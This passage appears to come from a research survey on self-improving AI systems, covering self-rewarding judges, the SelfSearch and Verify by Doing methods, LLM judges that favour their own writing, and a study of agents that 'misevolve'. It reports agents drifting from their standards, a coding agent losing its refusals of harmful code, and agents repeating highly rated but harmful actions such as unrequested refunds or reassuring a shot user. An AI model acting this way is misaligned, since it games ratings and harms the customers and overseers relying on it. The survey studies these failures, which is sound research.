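Bad marks would do some harm even if the judge never changed, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a frozen copy of the original judge. Both versions went through the same first update. When the marks started at 72.1% agreement, answer quality then fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When the marks started at 17.0%, it fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

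This is a clear loss of quality, at least by GPT-5's ratings, and most of the later damage came from letting the judge change. It looks like drift, but to call it self-serving revision we would also need to know whether the model's marks for its own answers rose as GPT-5's ratings fell. Zhu and colleagues propose moving back towards a fixed judge by weakening the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on a small set of sample answers. With this change, the small model finished at 84.4%, still below where it started, and the three stronger models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points of their final quality.

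Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of why the loop often settles down. They simplify it by using the model's own probability for an answer as the mark. If π_t(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x in round t, the reward is

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Each round seeks a model that earns more of this reward without moving too far from the present one. For a fixed weight β, the ideal update is

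$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three.

Fu and colleagues prove that the harm from an unconfident starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. They say the process moves towards internal consistency, which need not mean better answers. In the example, the model becomes nearly certain of whichever answer it already preferred, right or wrong. The drawing program reinforced its own choices in the same way under its first variance rule. Real self-rewarding is less extreme because a model can give a low score to an answer it was likely to write.

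### SelfSearch: revision without a score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes all scores from the search. The agent is a folder of instructions, tools and code around a language model, and it can rewrite anything in the folder. It starts with a command line and a file editor that can change a file only by replacing all of it. A fixed program outside the folder runs the agent, limits its budget and records what it does.

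The search follows two lines of descent, which differ in a short written direction. The "capability" direction asks for reusable tools that overcome a limitation. The "adaptive" direction asks for better ways of changing course when a plan fails. Each generation works like this:

1. Each agent receives an editable copy of itself and the records of the previous two rewriting sessions, one from each line. The records include the reasoning, the actions, their results and the changes to the code.
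2. It looks for a weakness that the records reveal, such as a failed edit or a long file that it struggled to read.
3. It changes its copy, runs its own checks and hands over to the new version.

After ten generations, Yang and colleagues tested the last agent in each line on three benchmarks. They did this once with GPT models and once with DeepSeek models, each time using a stronger model for the rewriting and a cheaper one for the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

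| Benchmark | GPT, first agent | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | DeepSeek, first agent | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve final results were better than the first agent's, one was the same and one was worse. The largest gain was 10 tasks, from 39 to 49 on Terminal-Bench. Many of the differences were only a few tasks, and Yang and colleagues ran only one search with each family of models.

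They also ran two searches that used scores from ten software tasks. On 110 other software tasks, the better of these two solved 77.3% with GPT and 86.4% with DeepSeek, while SelfSearch's capability agents solved 78.2% and 87.3%, one more task each time. SelfSearch cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek, and the scored searches cost between $7.53 and $12.35. Ten tasks give only a rough score, so a more accurate score might still be useful. With more time and reasoning, the DeepSeek capability agent solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the same number as Codex, the best of nine human-designed agent programs in a public comparison.

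The records probably helped a little. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method averaged 76.2% with GPT and 86.7% with DeepSeek over the two lines, compared with 74.2% and 83.8% without the records. When the first agent did all the rewriting, the averages were 74.6% and 83.8%.

### What the written goal contributes

Agents in SelfSearch have little to gain from revising their standard in their own favor, because they have no score to raise and each new version replaces the last whether or not it is better. But nothing corrects drift, so the standard has to come from the written instructions and what the language model learned in training.

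The two directions seem to have made little difference. Both lines produced nearly the same changes in a slightly different order, partly because each could read and copy from the other's records. They also kept returning to a few themes, and 35 of the 40 changes that Yang and colleagues list concern reading, searching or editing files, records and command output. The adaptive line was directed towards changing course, but only a few of its changes were about that.

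The goal, a second piece of text, may have mattered more. The GPT agents had the goal of "greater ability to improve agents, including itself". In the sixth generation, one of them built a tool for reading the records of past rewriting sessions, and every change in the last three generations extended that tool. Yang and colleagues checked 269 test tasks and found that neither of the final GPT agents had used the tool on any of them. The DeepSeek agents never built such a tool. Their goal put solving tasks first, and they had extra guidance to make changes that would help in ordinary work.

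Someone who had read the two goals could have predicted this difference, so by the test of prediction the goals contain an objective. The evidence is limited because the models also differed, and neither of the tests that removed part of the method changed the goal or the directions. Running the GPT search again with DeepSeek's goal would help separate the effect of the goal from that of the model.

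The last three generations of the GPT search are drift if the purpose was to solve tasks, but not if it was to improve agents. The final agents still did at least as well as the first one on every benchmark, so these generations don't show a loss of quality.

People's judgement also entered through the goal and the guidance, which Yang and colleagues refined during trial searches by reading what the agents did and how they changed their code. They didn't use benchmark results for this, but they presumably kept the wording that led to changes they thought sensible.

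The model's training probably supplied most of the solutions. Yang and colleagues point out that the agents' new tools, such as those for viewing a range of lines or replacing an exact piece of text, resemble designs people had already shown to work well for coding agents. As with the hyperagents' upper confidence bound, the model may have reproduced a known solution when given the problem. The changes also helped other models. GPT's test model solved 79.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the DeepSeek capability agent's code, slightly more than with any code from its own family's search.

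### "Verify by Doing": inspecting the work

SelfSearch asks an agent to notice its own difficulties. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin and colleagues have the agent inspect what its work has done. Their own method has an Actor, which does a task, and an Evaluator, which checks it. Each has instructions, rubrics and procedures that the system can rewrite while it works on a single task. The original Actor first makes two attempts. Each of the two later rounds then goes as follows:

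1. The present Actor and a proposed new version each attempt the task.
2. The Evaluator inspects the results with tools. For a budget, it might open the workbook and recalculate the totals instead of only checking that the right headings are there.
3. If there is a proposed new Evaluator, it inspects the same attempts, and a reviewer compares the two reports. The new Evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report whichever one comes first.
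4. A selector uses the Evaluator's findings to choose the best attempt so far. The new Actor takes over only if its own latest attempt clearly wins.
5. An editor proposes changes to the Actor, the Evaluator or both.

The system can't change the language model, the task request, or the instructions for the reviewer, selector and editor. All the revisions disappear when the next task begins.

The table gives average scores over three runs. The first two columns show the percentage of tasks completed, and the last shows how well documents met an expert rubric. The last row is for the search mentioned earlier that had access to the benchmark's own scores.

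| Method | Office workflows | Banking | Professional documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the original Evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| With an unchanging Evaluator | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| Search with benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Verify by Doing achieved 68% to 91% of the improvement over a single attempt that the search with benchmark scores achieved. It beat the best competing method without such scores by 2.3 to 4.1 points. Letting the Evaluator change added 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs, though it helped on all three sets of tasks. Better evidence that the changes help comes from a test in which the original and revised Evaluators chose from the same six attempts at each office workflow.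 The revised ones picked a successful attempt 4.6 percentage points more often, which can't be due to better attempts.

The task request and the state of the files and applications replace outside feedback. In one marketing task, the Actors failed to find a contact sheet. The Evaluator found it, and the editor turned the successful search into an instruction for the next Actor. A confident but false report is unlikely to pass this kind of check, because the result depends on whether the sheet is there.

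But the files supply only facts, and the language model still has to interpret them. In a finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's time stamp for a business date, and the system chose a failing attempt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the Actor, Evaluator and reviewer may share such errors. When the system adopted a new Actor and the two attempts it compared differed in quality, the new Actor's attempt was worse 22% of the time. The request and the files are therefore a weaker check than a label, which would have counted the finance attempt as a failure however the model interpreted the files. The method also doesn't carry revisions over from task to task, so drift has little time to build up, and these results can't show what would happen if it did carry them over.

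### Judges that prefer their own writing

Using the same model to generate and judge can cause a simpler bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries without saying who had written them, and asked which summary was better or which one the model had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence, because swapping the order changed the model's choice 25% of the time for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

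A model that prefers its own summaries may simply write better ones. To allow for this, one can add up two models' preferences for their own summaries over each other's. If both models give the first model's summaries a score of 0.6, the second gives its own 0.4, and the total is 1. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured itself. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternatives were written by people, but this method can't measure how much of that preference was bias.

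Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Further training on 500 articles raised the other two models above 90%, and models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. In another test, the researchers told the models who had written each summary but swapped the names. On one of the two sets of articles, both GPT models then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, though the effect did not appear on the other set or with Llama 2.

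These measurements capture the bias at one moment, so they don't show drift or a loss of quality. The bias also can't make a self-rewarding model favour its own work, because the model wrote all the answers it compares. The bias matters more when a model's work competes with work by people, as when the Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewers judged papers by a writer that used the same language model.

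### Safety after self-improvement

A system can also change in ways that its own checks don't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that summarised what it had learned from software tasks and consulted the summaries later. Before it had any summaries, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and complied successfully with 0.6%. After three rounds of software tasks, it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%. It presumably tried and failed in the remaining quarter of cases. The weights of its language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had not changed. A useful follow-up would test whether unrelated text of the same length has a similar effect.

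Training on self-generated data had a similar result. Safety scores fell in every such model that Shao and colleagues tested, including several trained with Absolute Zero's self-play. The decline was gradual in two models that they followed for 200 training steps. An agent that operates a computer no longer tended to avoid fraudulent websites.

The people who had trained the models to refuse would count these as losses, even if the agents got better at their tasks. They are also drift, because the agents were not rewarded for becoming less careful. Shao and colleagues also report that agents made and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time, though neither figure measures change.

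Another of their experiments comes closer to self-serving revision. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they gave agents records of past actions and the rating each had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned high ratings before, even though it harmed the customer or the business. One agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. Another had learned that reassurance earned high ratings, and advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

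The agents did not control their ratings, but the records changed how the agents understood their job. An agent that hands out refunds will probably earn better ratings without giving better service, whereas the coding agent would have been rated no lower if it had kept refusing to write harmful code. Testing only how well the agents did their usual work would not have revealed either problem.
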